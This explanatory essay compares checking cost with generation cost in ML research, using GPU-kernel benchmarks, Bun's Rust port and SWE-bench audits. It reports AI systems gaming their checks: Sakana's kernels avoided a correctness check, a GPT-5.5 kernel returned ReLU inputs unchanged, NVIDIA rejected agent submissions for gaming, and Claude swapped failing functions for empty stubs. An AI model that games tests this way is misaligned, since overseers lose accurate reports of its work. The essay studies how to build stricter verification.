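# How the cost of checking compares with the cost of producing results in machine learning research

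## What it costs to check a research result

Machine learning research produces claims about programs and methods, for example that a piece of code runs faster than the code it replaces, or that a new way of training gives better models. Before other researchers build on these claims, someone other than the claimant has to check whether they are true. Checking can take minutes or as long as the original research did. The difference matters more now that AI systems write code and run experiments cheaply, because new results add to reliable knowledge only as fast as people can check them.

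A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). If a researcher claims to have a faster kernel, a colleague can check by running the old and new ones on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. This takes an afternoon at most and doesn't require knowing how the new kernel was found.

Now suppose the colleague announces a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a fifth less computation. The sceptic has to train models with both the new method and the baseline, the existing method it was compared with. Each needs several runs, because runs that differ only in their seed (the number that fixes the randomness) give slightly different results. The baseline has to be tuned as carefully as the new method was, since almost any method looks good next to a poorly tuned baseline. If the sceptic wants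 to use the method on a large model, they also need to test scale transfer, which is whether a gain found on small models persists on large ones. In the end, only a large run can settle that. The whole check may take nearly as much computation as the colleague's own work, or more.

### Generation cost and checking cost

Generation cost, *g*, is the cost of producing one candidate result, including the experiments its producer runs to obtain it. Checking cost, *v*, is the cost of reaching a stated confidence that the result is right without simply trusting the producer. The checking ratio is *v* divided by *g*, measured when people do the work. It might be 0.01 for the kernel and near 1 for the training method.

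A training run can count as either generation or checking, depending on who does it. Generation includes the run that produced a claim and every test the producer made along the way. If an AI agent writes four hundred kernels, times them all and submits the fastest, all of that timing counts as generation. Checking is whatever a second party must add. When the inventor of a training method trains a baseline, the run counts towards *g*, but when a sceptic trains the same baseline again, that run counts towards *v*. Without some such rule, the ratio could take almost any value, depending on how much of the producer's own testing one counted as checking.

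The definition includes a "stated confidence" because nobody checks until they are certain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search in which the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with time spent. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix when found, and 600 minutes to fix when missed, checking saves time on average when more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 4 minutes when 2% of drafts are wrong to about 16 minutes when 20% are. The model is simplified (for example, it allows only one error per draft), and reading a draft is very different from retraining a network, but it gives a reason to doubt that *v* falls in proportion to the error rate as producers become more reliable.

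### The speed-up ceiling

Take a research group with a budget *B* that checks everything it produces. Each result costs *g* + *v*, so the group gets *B*/(*g* + *v*) results. Let generation become *s* times cheaper while checking costs what it did before. Each result now costs *g*/*s* + *v*, and output grows by the factor

speed-up = (*g* + *v*) / (*g*/*s* + *v*).

As *s* grows without limit, *g*/*s* approaches zero and the factor approaches (*g* + *v*)/*v*, or 1 + *g*/*v*. This limit is the speed-up ceiling, the largest factor by which free generation could multiply output if the cost of checking stayed the same.

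| Checking ratio (*v*/*g*) | Generation 10 times cheaper | Generation 100 times cheaper | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.5 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

If checking a result initially costs as much as generating it, the first tenfold cut in generation cost brings nearly all the possible gain in output, but if checking initially costs a hundredth as much, a second tenfold cut still multiplies output by more than five.

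This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have known since 1967: the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI in hardware design, using an example that matches the table's bottom row. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, a generator 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. The paper presents these figures as an illustration and adds that the result changes if AI also speeds up verification. Where AI systems can check reliably, *v* falls and the maximum overall speed-up rises.

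The factor *s* applies to the whole of *g*, including experiments. If computation accounted for nine tenths of the cost of inventing the training method, an AI system that wrote all the code for free would reduce the cost of generation by a factor of only about 1.1.

### When some candidates fail

This assumes every candidate is right. If only a share *p* pass, the group produces and checks an average of 1/*p* candidates for each one it accepts, so the average cost of an accepted result is (*g* + *v*)/*p*.

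Suppose a person takes 10 hours to produce a result, a colleague takes 1 hour to check it, and it always passes. Each result then takes 11 hours. Now suppose an AI system produces a candidate in 0.1 hours, the check still takes 1 hour, and one candidate in five passes. Each passing result takes 1.1/0.2, or 5.5 hours on average, of which 5 are spent on checking, including 4 on candidates that fail. The AI system produces candidates a hundred times faster than the person, but the whole process is only twice as fast. It would be 10 times as fast if every candidate passed. With one in five passing, even an AI system that produced candidates instantly would make the process only 2.2 times as fast. If fewer than one in ten passed, using the original AI system would take longer than leaving the work to the person.

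If a check takes six minutes instead of an hour, the same unreliable system gives a gain of about 10, and it stays worth using until its pass rate drops to around 2%. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, makes the general point that an unreliable generator is acceptable when verifying is far easier than generating. Formulas that include only the machine's costs don't capture this effect. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), for instance, calculates the cost of a correct answer from a language model as the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which leaves out human checking.

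*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, measured how long professional work takes to do and to check, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it, a checking ratio of 0.27. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred them to the expert's work 39% of the time. The speedup fell to 1.39 times after including the time to review each attempt and retry until one succeeded.

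That figure is probably too low. An attempt had to beat the expert's to pass, and when other experts looked again at the ones that lost, their commonest verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues also charged no review to the human's own deliverables. A newer model would win more often, too. But Lijo points out that in this workflow even instant and flawless drafts could not bring the gain above 404/109, about 3.7, unless review itself got faster. (If somebody reviewed the experts' work as well, the ceiling would be 1 + 404/109, or 4.7.)

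Dividing by *p* relies on two unstated assumptions. One is that every task is equally hard. *The Retry Tax* (2026) examines the case where difficulty varies. The tasks left over after failed tries are the harder ones, so each further success takes more tries. In the example above, if half the tasks pass three times in ten and the other half one time in ten, the average pass rate is still one in five, but getting an accepted result on every task takes an average of 7.3 hours per task, up from 5.5.

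The other assumption is that the check makes no mistakes. False acceptances, which are wrong results that pass the check, matter more when right results are rare. A check might accept every right candidate and 5% of the wrong ones. About a sixth of the results it accepts are then wrong if one candidate in five is right, but about five sixths are wrong if only one in a hundred is right. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, shows more generally that as new finds become rarer, the tolerable rate of false acceptance shrinks towards zero unless wrong candidates also become rarer. Producing many cheap candidates, most of them bad, can therefore raise the cost of checking each one.

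### Hours, compute and calendar time

The formulas treat cost as one quantity, but it includes human hours, compute and calendar time, and the ratio between checking and producing can differ for each. To check the training method, the sceptic might work for two days, use as much GPU time as the inventor did, and wait three weeks. Lijo keeps minutes and money in separate columns because how much a minute is worth depends on who is paying.

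Running more copies of an AI system reduces some of these costs. Copies can replace human hours on tasks they do well, but they don't add GPUs, so a hundred agents with different ideas for training methods compete for the same machines. More copies can save calendar time when work can run in parallel. Ten runs with different seeds can go side by side if there is enough hardware, but a single two-week run still takes two weeks. Elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. As *Between Spark and Silicon* notes, a faster generator may save no time if its output would have waited for a reviewer anyway.

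According to several authors, human judgment is the part of checking that extra copies of an AI agent reduce least. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats it as the serial part in Amdahl's law, but concedes that agents can still help people solve a larger number of routine problems in the same time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the whole economy as a race between a falling cost to automate and a cost to verify that is kept high by human time and slow feedback. Both are theoretical models that assume human checking is scarce, so finding out how scarce it is for a given kind of research requires empirical evidence.

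### Levels of checking

A checker can stop at different depths, and *v* depends on where.

**Reading** is the level of checking that takes the least effort. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates two hours for a full review and three reviews per paper. For the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one of the field's main conferences, that comes to 184,254 expert hours, or 92 working years. A reader can notice a missing baseline or a conclusion that goes further than its evidence, but can't establish by reading alone whether the code produces the numbers in the table.

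In a **rerun**, the checker executes the producer's own code on the same data. This takes as much compute as the original run and, if the code works, little labour. A rerun is most of the check for the kernel, because the claim is about that code. It settles much less for the training method, because it repeats any flaw in the original comparison. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) explains that a checker who reuses more of the original materials is more likely to get the same result, but that the result may still be wrong.

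**Partial replication** means repeating some of the experiments, or all of them at smaller scale. A sceptic can add seeds and tune the baseline properly. This costs less than a full replication, but a gain that holds up on a small model may still vanish on a big one.

**Full replication** means rebuilding the method independently and repeating the main experiments. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls the rebuilding labour-intensive, and cites a replication of results in reinforcement learning (training by reward) where the choice of random seed and reward scaling changed the apparent improvement. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) distinguishes a new implementation on the same data from one on different data, which tests more and takes more resources.

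Machine learning has no settled vocabulary for checking results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "replicable" for the same analysis on different data, but elsewhere the word means that someone wrote new code. Asking what the checker did is safer than relying on the term.

### What makes a check cheap

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists the tasks involved in reading a paper: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the stated and unstated assumptions, check whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. Most of the effort goes into judging validity, meaning whether the claims follow from what the author did. A reader can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract.

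Ma also observes that every verifier has to repeat this work. Each reader has to reconstruct the structure of the argument from the prose, though the author has already worked it out. If *n* readers each check a result, the total effort is *g* + *nv*, so a small saving in *v* can justify a good deal of extra work by the author. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint", a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions, alongside the paper. Nobody has yet shown that it saves readers time, and Ma grants that reproducing experiments needs separate treatment. Even if a paper described its training method more clearly, a sceptic would still have to train models to check the result.

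Work done in advance can reduce the cost of checking even further. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), notes that reading someone's code for errors in a programming exercise is tedious, but once good test cases exist, anyone can check any solution quickly. If writing the tests costs *T* and *m* candidates use them, checking each candidate costs *T*/*m* plus the small cost of running the tests. This is worthwhile when many candidates answer the same question, but a new training method tends to raise its own question, which needs its own tests.

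Wei names five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the outcome of the check tracks the real quality closely, with little noise;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

The kernel has all five, or nearly. The training method lacks speed for certain, and the differences between seeds make its check noisy.

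Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, because a system can learn from a huge number of attempts when each gets a quick and accurate score. If that is right, a low checking ratio both raises the ceiling and makes AI systems more likely to become good enough at the task to get near it. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that those benchmarks were easy to verify. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference somewhat. AI's success on easily scored tasks is well documented, but the record includes too few other tasks to show how AI systems do on them.

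## Faster GPU kernels

Neural networks repeat a few operations, such as multiplying matrices, an enormous number of times. PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to build their networks, comes with kernels for these operations. Engineers write new ones to suit a particular chip, or to fuse several operations into one program so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's main memory and read back. They then check the new kernel's outputs and speed against the PyTorch version.

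The outputs rarely match exactly, even when the new kernel is right. Computers round after most arithmetic steps, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The checker therefore sets a numerical tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, accept an output *y* against a reference value *r* if

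|*y* − *r*| ≤ τ + τ|*r*|,

where τ is 0.001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for a common 16-bit format. They run each kernel three times to warm up the GPU, then time ten more runs and take the mean.

A loose tolerance can let incorrect kernels pass. If the right answers are all around 0.0005, a kernel that outputs only zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.001. Some researchers use stricter tests. *The FM Agent* (2025), for example, tightened its tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. These changes make the test harder to pass by accident and require very little extra compute.

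### Estimating the ratio

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests pick the best, cut kernel optimisation "from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments". If "weeks" means two, optimising a kernel by hand takes an expert roughly 80 working hours.

The test itself takes about a minute. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts compiling a kernel at a minute or more, and thirteen runs take only a few milliseconds each. If an engineer also needs an hour to set up the comparison and look at the results, the checking ratio is 1/80, or about 0.01, and the speed-up ceiling is 81. If the engineer needs a whole afternoon, the ratio is 0.05 and the ceiling is 21. These figures assume that a trustworthy test harness (the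 code that feeds in the inputs, compares the outputs and times the runs) already exists.

### KernelBench and the Sakana episode

The best-known harness is part of *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford and Princeton. It contains 250 PyTorch programs for which language models try to write faster kernels. A hundred of the tasks are single operations, a hundred are short chains of operations, and fifty are whole networks. The score, fast*ₚ*, is the percentage of kernels that are both correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline. If a model gets 90 kernels out of 100 right, and 40 of those beat PyTorch, its fast₁ is 40%. A wrong kernel can raise the score only if it passes the harness's correctness check.

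In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a system of language models had equalled or beaten PyTorch on 186 of these 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. It claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. The team also released over 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could try the code.

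Within days of Sakana's claim of a speed-up, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the discrepancy to a subtle bug, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, which broadly meant that a kernel could get credit for answers it had not computed. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, also found that KernelBench's harness could pass a kernel that had computed only part of its output.

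A flaw like this does more damage in a search than in a single test. A kernel that skips work finishes sooner, so a system that keeps the fastest candidates will tend to keep those the harness has wrongly accepted. Rerunning Sakana's evaluation unchanged would presumably have reproduced the false speed-ups, so the outsiders needed a different test.

Sakana apologised, repaired the harness and promised a revised paper, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", as reported in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The revised paper, by Lange and colleagues, supports his estimate. On KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks, a later version of the system averaged a speed-up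 of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws.

### Stricter tests

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, has since repaired the benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of tasks had finished in microseconds, so launching a kernel took much longer than running it. The new version resizes the tasks to last between 1 and 15 milliseconds. It also fixes many of the 43 tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had filtered out, some because their outputs were too small for the error tolerance to be a meaningful check.

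The lab also recommends comparing every claimed time with the shortest time physically possible on the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU can perform at most 990 trillion a second in the relevant format. Any kernel reported to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be skipping work. This check takes one line of arithmetic and would catch the most exaggerated claims, but a kernel that skips a fifth of its work could easily stay within the limit.

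Zhang and colleagues made two further changes, the first to the test's inputs. The standard test draws numbers between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited this on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Because the test had no negative numbers, the model's kernel could pass by returning the input unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times. The stricter test also multiplies the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, without telling the model.

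The second change was to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench test leaves it off for the baseline, so a kernel could look fast just by using TF32.

Together these changes cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the other six models did better. Most of the drop came from correcting the poorly tuned baseline. That correction alone affected 21% of the tasks, while the hidden inputs alone affected 12%. Poorly tuned baselines also make training methods hard to compare, but here one line of code fixes the problem.

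Many individual gains survived the stricter tests. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and in a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, they averaged 1.63 times its speed on the chains of operations. The models also had no chance to test and revise their work. CUDA Agent, a system that can, reportedly beats PyTorch's optimising compiler on 100%, 100% and 92% of the tasks at KernelBench's three levels. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU, pero demostrar su ventaja exige mejores pruebas* points out that the stricter results don't refute this claim, because the set-ups differ so much. It adds that in early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

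Better evidence of what agents can do comes from SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 real models. NVIDIA's site runs and times every submission on its own hardware. For each workload it compares the kernel's time *t* with a baseline time *b* and with *h*, the shortest time the hardware allows:

score = (*b* − *h*) / ((*t* − *h*) + (*b* − *h*)).

A kernel that only matches the baseline's speed scores 0.5, and one that runs in the shortest possible time scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the shortest possible time is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 4 milliseconds scores 0.75. NVIDIA's researchers rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for gaming the test.

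Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, ran over a thousand agents at once, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 11 November 2026 their kernels ranked first on the three leaderboards they had entered. The leaderboard site timed the kernels at 4.4 times the baseline's speed on average and marked a kernel correct for each of the 235 problems. This result deserves more weight than most of the earlier claims because the site did the timing rather than the researchers.

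### What a passing kernel can still get wrong

A kernel may work only on the input shapes in the test. Qu and colleagues describe an early kernel that ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official workload, but gave wrong answers on other shapes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums. Fixing it cut the speed-up to about 4.2 times, though the search later reached 15.2 times by building on the repaired version. The team ran extra tests on about 95% of the kernels that set a new record for their problem, and some 4% of those failed despite passing the benchmark's own test, which is a fair estimate of how often a search that already takes some care accepts a wrong kernel.

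A kernel's speed advantage can also depend on the size of its inputs. When Lange and colleagues tried their optimised kernels on new input sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a more complex operation kept it. A specialised kernel may be enough for a company that always runs the same model at the same sizes, but a library has to serve users whose input sizes vary.

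Lowering precision is another easy way to make a kernel faster. One of Qu and colleagues' kernels passed on every shape, then overflowed (produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format) on extreme inputs. They dropped it, even though the best safe alternative at the time ran at less than half the baseline's speed. The standard test doesn't measure memory use, and Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

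Automatic tests don't show whether anyone will be able to maintain the code. Qu and colleagues' kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and most of them include instructions specific to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so moving to another kind of chip could mean rewriting them. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 23 hours to read a kernel of median length. If writing it takes two weeks, as assumed earlier, the ratio of checking time to writing time is about 0.3 instead of 0.01, though a person would probably need more than two weeks to write a kernel that long.

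A faster kernel may barely speed up the whole job. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If the kernel originally took a share *f* of training time, running it 1.23 times as fast saves *f*(1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19*f*. A saving of 1% implies that *f* was about 5%, so eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is still worthwhile when training is very expensive, but researchers can confirm it only by timing the whole job.

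Claims about whole systems are also harder for outsiders to test. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had taken about three days to get one of the company's models running on AMD's GPUs, writing or porting almost all the kernels, and that such work used to take six to twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* notes that the three days cover only prompt processing, the stage before a model starts to reply, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the model's speed on AMD's chips compares with its speed on NVIDIA's. People outside the company can't quickly test the claim without the kernels.

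### When one benchmark takes four hours

Some performance claims take much longer to test. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to design data systems, such as key-value stores, which save and look up records. The speed of such a system depends on how many users it serves at once, the mix of reading and writing, and how long it has been running. Benchmarking one candidate across several settings took them about four hours, compared with about a minute for a kernel. At that rate, a hundred candidates would occupy a test machine for nearly 17 days, and their searches ran for weeks.

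Most of that time counts as generation, since the producer needs it to find a good design. A sceptic who only wants to confirm the best design's speed can run one four-hour benchmark. A better language model doesn't make the benchmarks run faster, so AI shortens generation as a whole by much less than it shortens the time spent writing code.

Correctness is harder to establish than speed. When many users read and write at once, their operations can interleave in more ways than any test can cover. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent a budget of $50, and it produced a fast data store that lost some of its users' updates. In another, the agent's system performed very well, but someone who read the code found a data race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

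Zheng and colleagues propose that agents should prove their systems correct against a formal specification. Such proofs take a lot of work. For CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel that researchers verified this way, the proof was 13 times the size of the code. If a sceptic had to write the proof, checking could easily take more work than generation. If the producer supplies it, a program can check it, and the sceptic mainly has to check that the specification matches what users need. Zheng and colleagues have so far presented only a plan and preliminary experiments, so we don't yet know how much work the approach takes in practice.

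### Who pays for the harness

For kernels, a ratio of checking cost to production cost between 0.01 and 0.05 looks reasonable once a robust harness exists, as long as nobody has to read the code. Researchers at Stanford and their colleagues built the first widely used harness and released it for free. METR, Sakana, Meta, the AI company Cognition and others helped find its faults or built stricter versions. NVIDIA, which benefits when software runs faster on its chips, provides the GPUs used to time entries to SOL-ExecBench.

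Building and repairing a harness adds little time per check if enough people share it. If the work took 1,000 hours, spreading that over the 17,000 kernels in Sakana's archive would add three and a half minutes to each check. But the harness keeps needing repairs. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that models find new, often subtler exploits after each patch. It advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand, and those are the kernels people most want to use.

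A company that wants a kernel for one of its own operations can reuse existing timing code, but it has to choose the inputs, tolerance and baseline itself. If those choices take an engineer two days and the kernel took two weeks to write, the ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.2 for that kernel. The ratio falls towards 0.01 only if the company tests many more candidates for the same operation.

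## Code with a test suite

A kernel does one job, and its output can be checked against PyTorch's. Most research code does many jobs, such as loading data, scheduling training runs, saving models and scoring their outputs. Programmers check such code with a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A test for a data loader might supply five records, set the batch size to two, and confirm that the loader returns three batches, with one record in the last.

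Once a project has a test suite, people can check a change by running the suite instead of reading the code. At 300 lines an hour, the reading speed assumed earlier, a 3,000-line change takes ten hours to read. A suite might run in ten minutes however long the change is, and the person who runs it doesn't need to understand the new code.

A test suite checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The data loader could lose every record after the millionth, or slowly use up the machine's memory, and still pass. The tests also don't check whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. So most teams run the tests and also read the code. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, the suite runs automatically, and a colleague reads as much as they think necessary before merging the change into the main version. Running the tests takes very few resources, so *v* depends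 mostly on how much reading they make unnecessary.

### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days by supervising copies of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a conflict of interest. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and many of Bun's crashes came from releasing it twice or using it after release. Rust's compiler rejects most code with these faults.

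The old version of Bun, written in Zig, had 535,496 lines. Its tests are TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so the same tests could also run on the Rust version. On Linux, the 60,624 tests make about 1.39 million comparisons.

Claude first translated all 1,448 files, but none of the translated code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude fixed in parallel. The copies then worked through the failing tests. For each failure, one copy proposed a fix, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

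He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year by hand, or about 6,000 hours. Suppose an outside engineer spent two weeks (80 hours) running the suite, confirming that the tests ran, and sampling the code. The checking ratio would be 80/6,000, or about 0.013, and the speed-up ceiling would be 76. The pull request added 1,009,272 lines. Reading all of it at 300 lines an hour would take about 3,400 hours, which gives a ratio of 0.56 and a ceiling of 2.8. The test suite accounts for the difference, but Bun's developers had been building Bun since 2021. A project that had to write such a suite first would need to count that time too, and its figures would be very different.

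The tests missed some regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, and his team has since fixed all of them. One came from necessary code placed inside an assertion, a check for programming mistakes. Zig runs such code in every build, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the build users receive, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for users. Another came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

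The suite had gaps before the rewrite too. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release, which presumably passed the same tests. To find more bugs, the team now runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds the code huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests.

### What the engineer supervised

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code. He read the rules himself and tried them on three files. He then spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same directory disrupted one another's work with version-control commands. Later, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. These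 compiled but didn't do what the functions were supposed to do, much as some of Sakana's kernels passed a faulty harness.

A good test suite would catch most empty functions, as long as the tests run. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that they weren't being skipped. He also read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. This work counts towards *g* because he was the producer. Someone who relies only on the suite also depends on this work, perhaps without knowing it.

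A little outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun release in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version to its customers since June and that hardly anyone noticed.

Tests are unusually well suited to checking a translated program, because the old program defines what the new one should do. For a new feature, somebody has to decide what counts as right and write tests for it. If the same agent writes the feature and its tests, one misunderstanding can produce both wrong code and a test that the code passes.

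### Faulty tests

AI companies have relied on tests written by other people to measure their models' coding ability. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail without a fix, and others check that the rest of the code still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

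That review left many faults in place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- in 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation;
- in 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem description never mentioned;
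- 5.1% had other faults.

In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report didn't mention that name, so a correct fix that gave the function a different name would fail the tests.

These faults mostly cause the tests to reject correct work. The audit gives little evidence of how often the tests accept wrong work, because the auditors chose problems that a model tended to fail, and overly lenient tests are more likely to be found among problems that models pass. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark, so at least that share is faulty.

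OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

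This time, besides overly strict tests and misleading descriptions, the auditors found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted review identified insufficient coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. The best models by then passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, where a pass is weak evidence that the code is right.

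Strict tests do less harm in ordinary development than in a benchmark. A programmer whose fix fails because of a function's name can read the error and rename the function, or argue that the test should change, whereas a model in a benchmark never sees the hidden tests. Checking the tests takes a lot of work in either setting. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, just to find out which tests to trust.

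### Passing the tests and passing review

Even sound tests leave out much of what matters to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts. METR measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by asking four maintainers of three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written changes to code from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the reviewers didn't know which changes AI had written.

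Reviewers disagree, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers.

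Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the reported problem, which makes them false acceptances by the tests. Test scores clearly improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Many changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality.

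METR warns against reading this as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old.

The maintainers also reviewed changes for 27 issues where the AI's attempt had failed the tests, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The tests look much more reliable here than OpenAI's audit suggests. But the sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, and a test that could reject some correct fixes will still accept others.

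METR had earlier compared tests with its own staff's reviews on 18 harder tasks, using one model. The later study improves on that by using real maintainers and more models, but its code changes are smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Reviewers can find more to object to in larger changes, so the gap between passing tests and passing review may be wider for the work that people most want to hand over.

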